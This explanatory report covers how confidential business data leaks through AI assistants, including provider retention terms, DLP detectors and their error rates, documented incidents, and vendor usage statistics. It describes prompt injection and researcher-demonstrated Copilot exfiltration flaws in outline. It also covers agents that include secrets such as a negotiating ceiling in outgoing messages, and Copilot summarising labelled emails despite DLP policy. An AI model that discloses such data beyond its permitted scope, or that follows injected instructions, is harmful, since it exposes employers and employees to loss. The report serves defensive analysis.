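# Detecting Confidential Company Information in AI Assistants: Leaks, Classifiers and Data Loss Prevention

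## What counts as confidential, and how can an assistant leak it?

An AI assistant is a product built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft 365 Copilot. It answers written requests, called prompts, and may also read a company's files or act for the person using it. Employees use assistants to draft letters, summarise contracts and find faults in code, which requires sharing that material with the assistant. Some of it is confidential. Many companies want software that recognises confidential content on its way into or out of an assistant, before it reaches someone who should not have it. This is difficult because the wording of a sentence gives little indication of whether it is confidential.

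### Confidential from whom?

The sentence "We are closing the Leeds office in June" may be highly sensitive if the Leeds staff have not heard yet, but anyone may repeat it once the firm has announced the closure. Confidentiality also depends on who receives the information within a company. A human resources (HR) officer needs an employee's salary to run the payroll, but the employee's colleagues have no need to see it.

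The theory that best fits these cases is contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that whether information is private depends on how it flows. A flow has five parts: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. Changing one part can make a proper disclosure improper. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to offices, using simulated workplace tasks in which information moves down to staff, up to managers, sideways to peers, diagonally across the organisation or out to external parties. One of its examples of a bad flow is a buyer's walk-away price appearing in a message during the negotiation. The same figure would be routine in a memo to the buyer's own board.

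Contracts define confidential information more bluntly. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced by a newer version, covered information that a party labels confidential or that the other side "would reasonably understand to be confidential or proprietary". They excluded information that is public through no fault of the recipient, that the recipient already knew, or that it worked out independently. OpenAI's services agreement has much the same exclusions. A detector checking an unlabelled prompt has to apply something like the "reasonably understand" test, usually without knowing what the firm has already announced.

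Companies also sort their documents into tiers. Patronus AI, which sells tools for evaluating language models, describes a common scheme of public, internal, confidential and restricted data, where "restricted" means that a law or contract adds its own requirements. Tiers help with files, but text typed into a chat box has no tier, and a file's tier alone does not determine whether a particular colleague may read it.

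People do not fully agree on these judgements either. Fu and colleagues asked human annotators whether items in their test were proper to share, and their answers matched the intended ones between 82.5% and 95% of the time. A model had already revised those items until their status looked clear, so people probably disagree more about real office mail.

### Three kinds of secret, and three prompts

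Guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists personal data, confidential business data and security credentials as separate kinds of information an assistant can leak. Personal data identifies or describes a particular person. Confidential business data is information an organisation keeps from outsiders or from most of its staff, such as pay, deal terms, forecasts and unreleased plans. A credential (also called a secret) is a password, key, token or connection string that grants access to a system.

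The categories overlap, most obviously in pay, which is both personal information and something the company wants kept quiet. They still need separate names, because software that finds one kind can miss another. When Patronus AI released a test set of business text in October 2023, it argued that detectors built for personal data find addresses and phone numbers but miss most revenue figures, salary details and notes on strategy. Patronus had a product to promote, but its point follows from what those detectors look for.

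Three invented prompts show the difference. Each has a harmless twin that shares much of its vocabulary.

- The Dana prompt: "Move Dana to band 7 at 182k from March, but don't tell the team yet." Its twin is a question about typical salaries, such as what a senior engineer in Chicago usually earns.
- The Larkspur prompt: "Summarise why we would go to $41 a share for Larkspur but no higher." Its twin is a published news item reporting a bid of $41 a share for Larkspur.
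- The log prompt: an engineer pastes an error log and asks why a service keeps failing, and one line of the log contains the live password to a database. Its twin is a tutorial with the same line and a placeholder where the password would go.

The Dana prompt is both personal data and confidential business information. No single word in it is secret, since even "182k" could be the mileage on a van. The best clue is the request not to tell the team. The Larkspur prompt contains no personal data, yet a seller who read it would know to hold out for $41. Its twin has the same company and number, so the confidential parts are "but no higher" and the fact that "we" are the bidder.

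The password is easier to define as confidential than the other two because it is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, whatever the context. It is also the only one of the three that the company can cancel. An administrator can change it within minutes, but a seller who has learned a price will still know it.

Real offices hold messier material than this. Fu and colleagues sorted their sensitive items into nine types, including legal records, source code and board papers on merger targets. Two of the types are unprofessional chatter, such as gossip or complaints, and private messages about family or health. These aren't business secrets in the usual sense, but an assistant still does harm if it quotes an employee's complaints about a manager to that manager.

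### Ways out

The simplest leak happens without any malfunction, when an employee pastes text into an outside service and another company's computers then hold it. The Isle of Man centre gives the example of someone who asks for a summary of a customer's email thread without noticing the phone numbers and account details further down. *SafeGPT* (2026), a design for a filter around company assistants, treats this kind of disclosure as irreversible, which seems right for the Dana and Larkspur prompts.

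How serious the leak is depends on the account used. Pasting the Larkspur prompt under a business contract resembles sending a file to an outside law firm, because the recipient owes the company a duty of confidence. With an unmanaged account, meaning a personal or otherwise uncontrolled account used for work, the recipient owes the employer no such duty, and the employer usually has no record that anything left the company.

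The service may then keep the conversation in logs, which its staff may be able to read. A fault or a carelessly shared link may expose the text to strangers. The service may also train a later model on the conversation. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, warns that data a user supplies may later appear in a model's answers. Storage seems a more immediate risk than training, because a log preserves the exact words and a model reproduces its training text only sometimes.

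Information can also leak without leaving the company. An internal assistant searches the firm's own documents, and Microsoft says that its Copilot follows the permissions already in force across Microsoft 365. Those permissions don't protect against oversharing, a problem at many firms, in which files are open to more employees than their owners intended. If the spreadsheet with Dana's new salary sits in a folder that everyone can open, a colleague who doesn't know it exists may find it just by asking the assistant about band 7. The Isle of Man centre describes a milder version, in which an employee asks how refunds work for one customer and also gets that customer's details and some internal notes.

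Logs can expose confidential information to more people inside the company. Microsoft tells Copilot Chat users that it records their prompts and the responses, and that their IT administrator can view the records. So a manager who types the Dana prompt may have shown the new salary to an administrator outside HR. Companies need such records to investigate leaks, but keeping them creates another place from which information can leak.

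An agent, meaning an assistant that takes actions such as sending email, can leak information by itself, without an attacker. In the set-up that Fu and colleagues use, an agent receives a task, searches mail, chats and meeting transcripts, and collects items. Some are essential to the task and others must not reach the recipient. The agent leaks information if its final message includes any of the second kind. Suppose someone asks an agent to write to Larkspur's advisers about the timetable for talks. The timetable and the $41 ceiling may well be in the same meeting notes, and an agent trying to be thorough could include both.

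Sometimes an attacker causes the leak through prompt injection, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes as input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The input need not come from the user, since agents may carry out hostile instructions embedded in web content, as Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) note in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*. OWASP's August 2026 list ranks prompt injection first and sensitive information disclosure second, according to SC Media. The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement of the danger more than a count of known cases.

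### What providers promise

Business contracts govern what a provider may do with the text it receives, and the large providers have similar terms on training. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* states that the company does not train on data from its business products or its API (the interface other software uses to send requests to a model) unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's commercial terms, in a copy kept by ConductAtlas, bar training on customer content, although a customer can allow it under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*. Microsoft makes the same promise about prompts, responses and the company data that Copilot reads.

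Anthropic's consumer terms, also in ConductAtlas's copy, permit training unless the user opts out. Even if the user opts out, the company may train on conversations the user has sent as feedback or that it has flagged for safety review. The rule that applies to the Dana prompt therefore depends on whether the manager uses a work or personal account.

A provider that promises not to train on a company's data still stores a copy of it. According to OpenAI's API documentation, the company keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic also deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, but it keeps content that its classifiers flag as a policy violation for up to two years. Chat products keep much more, because users want to return to old conversations. ChatGPT's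 business plans save chats until the user deletes them, though owners of an Enterprise workspace can set a time limit of at least 90 days.

Some customers negotiate zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines this as keeping neither prompts nor responses once the request is complete. Even then, OpenAI retains images it flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Some API features, such as stored files, hold their contents until the customer deletes them, and anything the assistant passes to a third party's tool falls under that party's policy.

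In June 2026 Anthropic narrowed its zero-retention option by requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models, on the ground that some misuse only shows up across many requests (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*, 2026). By November the rule covered versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic offers eligible customers temporary zero retention on the Fable models for their own internal applications while it phases in a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud storage. OpenAI is introducing a comparable system and, in its documentation, reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular models for particular customers, with written notice.

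Customers mostly have to take these promises on trust, though OpenAI's agreement entitles them to request an independent auditor's report once a year. Promises about retention and training also don't prevent an assistant from showing Dana's salary to a colleague who shouldn't see it.

### Checks, and how to count their mistakes

Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects content and warns, blocks or logs when the content is about to go where policy forbids. Companies used it on email and file transfers long before AI assistants existed. With an assistant, the two obvious places to inspect are the input and the output. An input-side check examines a prompt or uploaded file before the model receives it. An output-side check examines what the assistant has retrieved or written before the user receives it. *SafeGPT* combines both checks.

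Checks on prompts, answers and agent actions catch different leaks. A check on prompts can stop a pasted log containing a password before it leaves the company. It is little help when a colleague asks "What is Dana's salary?", because the secret is in the answer. An agent's email needs its own check before it is sent, because the person who gave the agent its task may never read the email.

Three numbers measure how well any such check performs. Recall is the share of confidential items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are confidential. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse, but a check with a low false-positive rate can still have low precision when confidential items are rare.

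Suppose that staff send 10,000 prompts in a week and 100 of them are confidential. A detector flags 90 of the 100, so its recall is 90%. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of just 2%. Only 90 of its 288 warnings are therefore correct, a precision of 31%, and more than two in three warnings interrupt someone who did nothing wrong. If confidential prompts were rarer, the same detector's precision would be even lower.

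The choice of harmless prompts matters just as much. A detector that never flags requests for lunch menus may still flag every question about typical salaries. Such questions are hard negatives, the machine-learning term for harmless examples that closely resemble confidential ones. A false-positive rate that a vendor measured without hard negatives is a poor guide to how the detector will behave in an HR or finance department, where people type such prompts all day.

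## What leaks have been documented?

There are few public reports of leaks through AI assistants, and most concern Samsung, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic or a US government agency. Reporters could usually establish roughly what material got out, but seldom who read it or whether anyone came to harm.

### Pasted prompts

In spring 2023, Samsung Electronics lifted a ban on ChatGPT, and within about three weeks employees had leaked confidential information to it three times. Dark Reading's *Samsung Engineers Feed Sensitive Data to ChatGPT, Sparking Workplace AI Warnings* describes the leaks, citing The Economist Korea. One engineer pasted in faulty source code from a semiconductor database and asked ChatGPT to fix it. Another employee pasted in code for identifying defects in Samsung equipment, hoping to optimise it. A third asked ChatGPT to produce minutes of an internal meeting. Like the engineer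 in the log prompt, all three disclosed confidential material while seeking help with a routine task.

The leaked information went to OpenAI. At the time, ChatGPT saved conversations by default and OpenAI used them for training, as Jo (2023) noted in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak*. OpenAI warned in its user guide that it could not delete specific prompts from a user's history. One security executive told Dark Reading that whatever a user shares becomes part of the next model, though no one outside OpenAI could know that. According to Jo, Samsung's semiconductor division found the three cases itself, but it was unclear whether the information had reached other users. No one has published a figure for the damage, and Samsung did not answer Dark Reading's questions.

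Samsung first responded by limiting prompts to 1,024 bytes, or roughly 170 words of English. That limit hinders someone pasting a long file of source code, but it doesn't stop the Larkspur prompt, which is under 100 bytes. The company then banned generative AI tools on work computers from 1 May, at least in the division that makes phones and appliances. Fortune (2023) reported that the memo threatened dismissal and mentioned an employee's leak without giving specifics. Other firms, including SK hynix, Posco and several large American banks, restricted the tools at about the same time. Those restrictions show that the firms were worried, but they don't establish that the firms had leaks of their own.

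Samsung has since changed course. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced in June that all Samsung Electronics staff in Korea, and all staff in its phone and appliance division worldwide, would get ChatGPT Enterprise. AI News linked the rollout to the restrictions from three years earlier. A Samsung engineer can now paste the same faulty code into ChatGPT, but under a contract that limits what OpenAI may do with it.

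Dark Reading also reports two anonymous cases from Cyberhaven, which sells data protection software. In one, an executive pasted their company's 2023 strategy document into ChatGPT to turn it into slides. In the other, a doctor entered a patient's name and diagnosis to have it write a letter to an insurer. Both cases are believable, but outsiders can't check them.

On 27 January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. CISA helps defend American federal networks. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that none of the documents was classified, but they were marked "for official use only". CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), blocked ChatGPT for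 most employees at the time, and Gottumukkala had asked for an exception soon after arriving in May. One official said that automated security alerts went off several times in the first week of August alone.

Politico attributes this account to four unnamed DHS officials. CISA's spokesperson confirmed that Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT, with permission and "with DHS controls in place", but said he last used it in mid-July. That seems inconsistent with alerts in August, unless they came weeks after the uploads. If the officials are right, the software detected the documents but did not block their upload. Several alerts in a single week also suggest that uploads continued after the first one.

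Senior DHS officials reviewed whether the uploads had done any damage, but their conclusions are not public. On 5 February, Senate Judiciary Committee chairman Grassley (2026) wrote to ask Gottumukkala whether the reports were accurate, what the review had found, and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the documents. Later that month DHS moved Gottumukkala to another post. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) reports the move alongside wider doubts about Gottumukkala's qualifications, including a failed polygraph test, so the move does not show what DHS concluded about the uploads.

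### Shared links that anyone could search

Most assistants let a user share a conversation by creating a web page for it and sending someone the link. In 2025 ChatGPT's sharing window also had an option to make the conversation discoverable by search engines. Fast Company then found thousands of ChatGPT conversations in Google's results. The conversations did not name their users directly, but several contained enough detail to help a reader identify the user, according to Fortune (2025).

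OpenAI removed the option within days. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called it "a short-lived experiment" that gave people too many chances to share things by accident, and said the company was working to remove the pages from search results. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences*, blamed the episode on how hard it is to design such a choice so that people understand it.

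By then, a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 of the indexed conversations. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports that they include the alleged texts of non-disclosure agreements and discussions of confidential contracts. This is the clearest public evidence that confidential business information reached strangers through an assistant. However, the agreements may not be authentic, and it is unknown whether a competitor or counterparty ever read one.

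The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1186* covers shared conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Grok and others in 2024 and 2025, which reportedly exposed access tokens and sensitive business data. In July 2026, members of a Reddit forum noticed that a particular search phrase brought up a long list of shared Claude conversations on Google, as Nolan (2026) reported in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*. The topics included programming and work notes, and some of the conversations reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. The search phrase soon stopped working, but many of the pages stayed online for anyone who already had the link.

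Anthropic and Nolan explain this differently. Anthropic says that it doesn't give search engines a list of shared conversations and that nobody can guess the links, so a page becomes findable only when people pass its link around. Nolan puts more of the blame on the sharing features, which leave the pages open to search engines, often without the user's knowledge. Both could be right, since an employee who posts a link in a forum to get help with code probably isn't thinking about search engines.

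Because these pages were public, academics could study them in bulk. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for private data in 100,342 shared conversations from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, and flagged 8,131 of them, about 8%. Most of the flagged data identified users or their location, and about 3% was authentication data such as access tokens. In the longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation, which may mean that people grow less careful as they chat.

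The 8% is not an estimate of how often company secrets leak. Mollaeefar and colleagues looked for private data about people, so they could have missed the Larkspur prompt. They also studied only conversations that people had chosen to share, which presumably include fewer of the more sensitive ones.

### The Copilot fault CW1226324

In early 2026, a safeguard that companies had turned on stopped working. It relied on sensitivity labels, tags such as "Confidential" that other software can read and enforce. A company can write a DLP policy that prevents Copilot from using items with a given label. A labelled item may still appear among the sources listed under an answer, but Microsoft says Copilot does not open it or use its contents.

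Copilot Chat nevertheless summarised labelled emails in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 and attributed it to an unspecified "code issue". Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that emails in other folders do not appear to have been affected. Its lead author, Tony Redmond, wondered how Microsoft's testing had missed the problem, since Sent Items is an obvious place to find confidential mail.

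Microsoft dates the fault to 21 January 2026. Office365ITPros reads this as the date customers first reported it, but The Stack found it unclear whether it was that or the date of the update that caused the fault. Microsoft issued its first alert on 3 February and began deploying a fix within three hours. It described the fault in the alert as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages", which sounds minor, and the fault got little attention until BleepingComputer reported it two weeks later. The fix was still reaching the last affected customers on 19 February.

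This fault let Copilot process messages it was supposed to skip, but it did not show people each other's mail. Suppose the manager in the Dana example emails HR about the new salary and labels the message "Confidential". A copy stays in the manager's Sent Items. When the manager later asks Copilot to summarize the week's correspondence, the summary includes Dana's 182k. The manager wrote that figure and learns nothing new, but the company had decided that Copilot should not process such messages at all. The summary might also end up in an unlabeled document, where the next piece of software would not detect anything to protect.

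Microsoft made the same distinction in a statement to The Stack. It said that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", because Copilot returned only emails that the user had written. It conceded that Copilot is meant to exclude protected content and had failed to. It also said that its "data protection policies remained intact", which is true only in the sense that customers' policies were still in place, though Copilot was not following them. In an advisory quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft 365's buggy Copilot 'Chat' has been summarizing confidential emails*, Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot was summarising labelled messages even where a customer had configured a DLP policy.

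The summaries may have included text written by other people. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* assumes that Copilot could read whole threads in the two folders, including the messages a user was replying to, although the user had already received those messages.

No evidence has emerged that an employee read a colleague's mail because of this fault, but Microsoft has not said how many users were affected. It also did not answer The Stack's questions about whether data had left any organisation or crossed a boundary inside one. Harry Mylonas, a cloud governance specialist, warned executives who think that labelling a document is enough that "your security is only as strong as the provider's latest code push". Companies that rely on labels therefore have good reason to test occasionally whether the labels still restrict Copilot. Redmond's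 test is easy to copy. He labelled an email about an invented "Project Bunny" as confidential and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. He ran the test after the fix had arrived, so it shows how the policy should work, not how it failed.

### Files that too many colleagues can open

Oversharing is probably the most familiar danger of an internal assistant, but it is the least publicly documented. One viral example is fictional, as John (2026) makes clear in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*. Kyler Cheatham, who co-founded a technology advisory firm, posted the sketch on 1 December 2026. In it, an employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and advises her to plan around her job ending in February.

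The article also quotes Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, a start-up that raised $125 million in August to police AI agents inside companies. Bargury told John that Zenity has seen "many cases" in which agents revealed material information to employees who should not have had it. He has relevant experience, but Zenity profits when firms worry about such leaks. The article gives no company, date or number of cases, so an outsider cannot examine any of them.

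The claim is still plausible because it doesn't require anything to malfunction. John notes that Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks when a company introduces Copilot. Bargury also argues that an assistant makes old permission mistakes matter more. Companies could leave a folder open for years without much harm, because finding the one interesting file in it took hours of dull searching and most people gave up, whereas an agent can keep searching. On this account, the number of leaks can rise even if nobody changes any permissions.

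These leaks are also unlikely to become public. A real person in Brenda's position might tell a friend or a lawyer. Her employer would restrict access to the folder and have no reason to announce the leak.

### Flaws that researchers demonstrated

Security firms have repeatedly shown that prompt injection could make Microsoft's Copilot products give up data. Microsoft has patched the four flaws, or sets of flaws, that drew the most attention. Aim Security found EchoLeak in 2025, and Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Varonis found SearchLeak in 2026. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes a theft that the flaw "could have enabled", not one that took place. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually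 asking it questions about itself* reports that Microsoft took from December 2025 to August 2026 to fix CoSnitch, another flaw Varonis found, and that Varonis saw no evidence of abuse. Cato AI Labs made ReLeak, a group of three flaws, public on 3 December 2026; Microsoft had fixed them by 15 November. Cato knows of no attacks that used them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

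These demonstrations matter even without known victims. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that ReLeak came about a year after the same team had exposed a similar flaw, and that the researchers complained that "too little progress has been made". Exploitation may also have gone undetected, since a careful attacker would try to leave no trace. But a demonstration only shows what an attacker could have taken, so it should not be counted as a company's actual loss.

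### What case reports cannot show

News coverage often blurs that difference. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", although it was the work of researchers who reported their findings. Incident databases can make the problem worse. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an AI incident monitor whose summaries are AI-generated and do not represent its official views. One summary, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls*, classes CW1226324 as "direct harm" involving unauthorised access to private emails, but nothing that Microsoft or its customers have described supports that.

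The same monitor has two entries for the 2023 Samsung leaks. The OECD's *Samsung Employees Leak Sensitive Data to ChatGPT, Raising AI Confidentiality Concerns* (2023) dates from the time of the leaks. The OECD's *Samsung Data Leak Caused by Employee Use of Generative AI Tools* (2026) followed on 27 June, six days after OpenAI announced its deal with Samsung, which probably brought the old story back into the news. Anyone counting entries by year would therefore count the 2023 leaks again in 2026.

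Missing cases are a bigger problem than duplicates. Each of the leaks above became public because somebody noticed it and talked about it. Officials spoke to Politico, Reddit users compared search results, and customers complained to Microsoft. But if a banker types the Larkspur prompt into a personal account at home, the bank's software won't detect it. If the text later reaches Larkspur's advisers, they will hold out for $41 without saying why, and the bank may attribute the result to a tough negotiation.

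Some kinds of secret are also easier to spot than others. A stranger looking through 100,000 leaked conversations can recognise an access token or a home address at once, but probably wouldn't recognise the Leeds office closure as confidential. Public cases are therefore a poor guide to how often confidential business information leaks, and a year without headlines is poor evidence that a company has kept its own secrets.

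## How much confidential data do employees send to assistants?

The best-known estimates of how often employees leak confidential data to AI tools come from LayerX, Zscaler, Cyberhaven and Harmonic Security, whose software logs what employees send to these tools. Each firm published its own figures and also sells software to prevent the leaks it counts.

The headline numbers appear to conflict, in large part because they use different units. LayerX's *Enterprise AI and SaaS Data Security Report 2025* (2025) reports that 77% of employees paste data into generative AI tools. *AI Usage at Work Is Exploding* (Coles, 2025), which uses Cyberhaven's records, classes 34.8% of the corporate data employees enter as sensitive. Harmonic Security's *New Research* (2025) classes 8.5% of prompts as sensitive, and Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026) counts 410 million rule violations in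 ChatGPT alone.

| Publisher | Sample | Unit | What counts as sensitive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerX, October 2025 | Browser users at corporate customers, number not given | People, pastes and files | Personal or payment-card data | 77% paste anything, 22% paste sensitive data; 40% of uploaded files are sensitive |
| Coles, for Cyberhaven | 7 million workers | Corporate data entered into AI tools | Whatever the customer's own rules mark | 34.8% |
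| Harmonic Security | Tens of thousands of prompts from 2024 | Prompts | Five categories, judged by small language models | 8.5% |
| Zscaler | Customers' traffic in 2025 | Rule violations and bytes | Whatever breaks a DLP policy | 410 million violations in ChatGPT; 18,033 terabytes sent to all AI tools |

### Three versions of the 77%

LayerX's claim that 77% of employees paste data into AI tools must mean 77% of those who use AI tools, because the same report finds that only 45% of employees use them. TechRadar's *Watch out* interprets the figure this way too. That is about 35% of all employees, and the data they paste could be of any kind, including a paragraph from a public website. LayerX's figure for pasting personal or payment-card data is 22%, but it is unclear what group this is a share of. It is about 10% of all employees if it means 22% of AI users, or about 8% if it means 22% of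 those who paste.

The headlines made the much stronger claim that 77% of employees share company secrets, as in Underhill's *77% of Employees Leak Data via ChatGPT, Report Finds* (2025) and People Matters' *77% of employees share company secrets on ChatGPT*. But in the text of both articles, 77% is ChatGPT's share of visits to online language models. The OECD's *Widespread Corporate Data Leaks via ChatGPT Use by Employees* (2025), another of its monitor's AI-generated summaries, states that 77% of employees paste "sensitive company data".

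The market-share figure comes from LayerX's *Enterprise GenAI Security Report 2025* (2025), published earlier the same year. The two reports have similar titles and each contains a 77% figure, which probably explains the confusion. The claim that nearly one in five employees paste data into AI tools also comes from the earlier report, which found that about 18% of all enterprise users did so. These users pasted an average of 6.8 times a day, and 3.8 of those pastes included what LayerX called corporate information. Underhill and People Matters attribute these figures to the October report.

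The 18% and the 35% both measure pasting among all employees, and the second is about twice the first. Use may have grown between the reports, or LayerX may have counted over a longer period, since it gives no time window for either figure. Neither report gives the share of employees who paste company secrets. "Corporate information" is a much wider category and could include information that isn't secret.

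### How 8.5% and 34.8% can both be correct

Harmonic's figure is a share of all prompts, including requests to edit a blog post. Cyberhaven's is a share of the corporate data that employees put into AI tools, so it excludes questions that contain no company material.

Suppose staff send 1,000 prompts, each containing at most one piece of company data. Company data appears in 244 of them, and in 85 of those it is sensitive. Harmonic's method divides the 85 by all 1,000 prompts, which gives 8.5%, while Cyberhaven's divides the same 85 by the 244 prompts containing company data, which gives 34.8%.

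This shows only that the figures are compatible. The firms may still disagree about what is sensitive, since Harmonic applied one set of language models to everybody's prompts and Cyberhaven relies on rules set by each customer. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) counts any data those rules mark as sensitive, and leaves out customers whose rules mark everything. The same spreadsheet sent to ChatGPT could therefore count as sensitive at one company and not at another. Coles also doesn't explain whether the 34.8% is a share of bytes, files or pastes. If it is bytes, one long contract could count for more than hundreds of short questions.

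Harmonic Security examined 1 million prompts and 20,000 uploaded files from April to June 2025 and found sensitive information in 4.37% of the prompts and 22% of the files. The gap makes sense because people type questions but upload whole documents. LayerX found a higher rate for files, 40%, even though it counts only personal and payment-card data and Harmonic also counts source code and merger documents. The difference must therefore come from the firms' customers or from how readily each firm's detector flags something.

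LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026) counts conversations instead, and finds sensitive data in 6.48% of them. A conversation counts if even one of its prompts is sensitive, and conversations average about five prompts, so the share of prompts that are sensitive could be as low as 1.3%.

The published trends go in opposite directions. Harmonic's rate fell from 8.5% in 2024 to 4.37% in the second quarter of 2025, and its figures for the whole of 2025 suggest an even lower rate. Security Boulevard's *Massive Amounts of Sensitive Data Being Shared with GenAI Tools* (2026) reports that Harmonic analysed 22.4 million prompts and found 17% of exposures on personal or free accounts. It also reports 98,034 sensitive instances, 87% of them in the free version of ChatGPT. These numbers are consistent only if the 98,034 instances are just those on personal or free accounts, which would make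 the total about 577,000, or 2.6 for every 100 prompts.

Cyberhaven's share rose from 10.7% to 27.4% to 34.8% in successive years, and its 2026 report gives 39.7%. But the last figure is a share of "interactions" rather than of corporate data, and it comes from hundreds of thousands of employees at 222 companies rather than 7 million workers. Harmonic also changed its sample. The two rates could diverge even with perfect data, because Harmonic's rate would fall if employees began asking assistants many more trivial questions, while Cyberhaven's original measure would not change.

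### Violations and terabytes

Zscaler reports 410 million violations but gives no total to compare them with. A violation means that content matched a DLP rule, and the count includes attempts, so some of the text may never have reached ChatGPT. Zscaler says its customers blocked 39% of all AI transactions in 2025.

The number of violations Zscaler counts rises when employees use ChatGPT more, even if they are no more careless than before. It also rises when Zscaler gains customers or existing customers switch on more rules. A bank that starts flagging every prompt that contains a client's name might double its violations without any change in what its staff type.

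Growth in use could account for most of the recent increase. Infosecurity Magazine's *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* reports that violations in ChatGPT rose 99% in a year. Zscaler (2026) found that AI transactions of all kinds rose 83%. If ChatGPT use grew at that rate, violations per transaction rose only about 9%, which stricter rules could easily explain. This comparison is rough because Zscaler's violation data cover only June to December. Other firms' counts may also reflect growth in use. Palo Alto Networks' *GenAI's Impact* (2025) reports that monthly AI-related data security incidents rose 2.5 times while AI use was also surging. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026) recorded 38.1 million movements of data into and out of AI tools in June 2026, up 80% from a year earlier.

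Zscaler's counts depend heavily on what it calls a violation. Claremont Graduate University's *New Release* (2025) summarises a different Zscaler report, on incidents that its systems blocked in 2024, which counted 4.2 million violations across AI applications. But if 410 million is a 99% increase, ChatGPT alone had about 206 million violations a year earlier. That is roughly fifty times as many, so the two reports can't be counting the same thing.

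Not every violation involves a mistake. Zscaler (2026) lists 242 million violations for Codeium, a coding assistant. Programmers who use such a tool will probably trigger a rule that protects source code constantly, even where the company has approved the tool.

The 18,033 terabytes are an even poorer measure of how much confidential data employees send. Grammarly is the largest named recipient, with 3,615 terabytes, ahead of ChatGPT with 2,021. It checks people's writing, so it receives a great deal of harmless text. Zscaler compares the total with 3.6 billion digital photos, or about 5 megabytes per photo. More than 50,000 copies of the Larkspur prompt would fit in the space of one such photo, so a leak of the buyer's limit would not noticeably change the total.

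### Personal and other unmanaged accounts

Estimates of how much AI use goes through unmanaged accounts vary widely, and LayerX's are mostly the highest. Its two 2025 reports put the share of AI access through non-corporate accounts at 71.6% and then 67%. In the later report, such accounts made up 82% of pastes but only 39% of file uploads. By 2026, LayerX found that 47% of conversations took place under personal identities. Of the conversations under corporate identities, 14% used a personal licence, which brings the total share outside a company licence to about 55%.

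Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) repeats the 47% using data from LayerX, which Akamai has bought, so it isn't a second measurement. At one point it also describes the 14% as a share of all conversations, but LayerX meant only conversations under corporate identities.

Cyberhaven's figures show a sharper fall. BetaNews' *AI adoption poses risks to corporate data* reported, using Cyberhaven data up to March 2024, that 73.8% of workplace ChatGPT use went through non-corporate accounts. In Cyberhaven's 2026 report, the share was 32.3%. LayerX's 2026 figure for ChatGPT is almost twice that, at 62%, though the two firms' figures for Claude are close (58% and 61%).

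Harmonic Security reports less use of personal accounts than LayerX does. In 2024, 53.5% of sensitive prompts in its data went to ChatGPT's free tier, but in 2025 personal and free accounts together made up 17% of exposures. For July to September 2025, Harmonic reported 12% use of personal accounts in a sample it described as "security-conscious enterprises". Such companies may well block personal accounts, which would explain much of the difference from LayerX.

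All three firms' figures fall over time, even though they count different things, so it is fairly likely that work is moving to company accounts, as it has at Samsung. The level is harder to estimate. An employee who plans a holiday using a personal account on a work laptop adds to LayerX's 47% without revealing anything about the employer, but anything the same employee types into a phone at home goes unrecorded.

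### Pay, deals, source code and credentials

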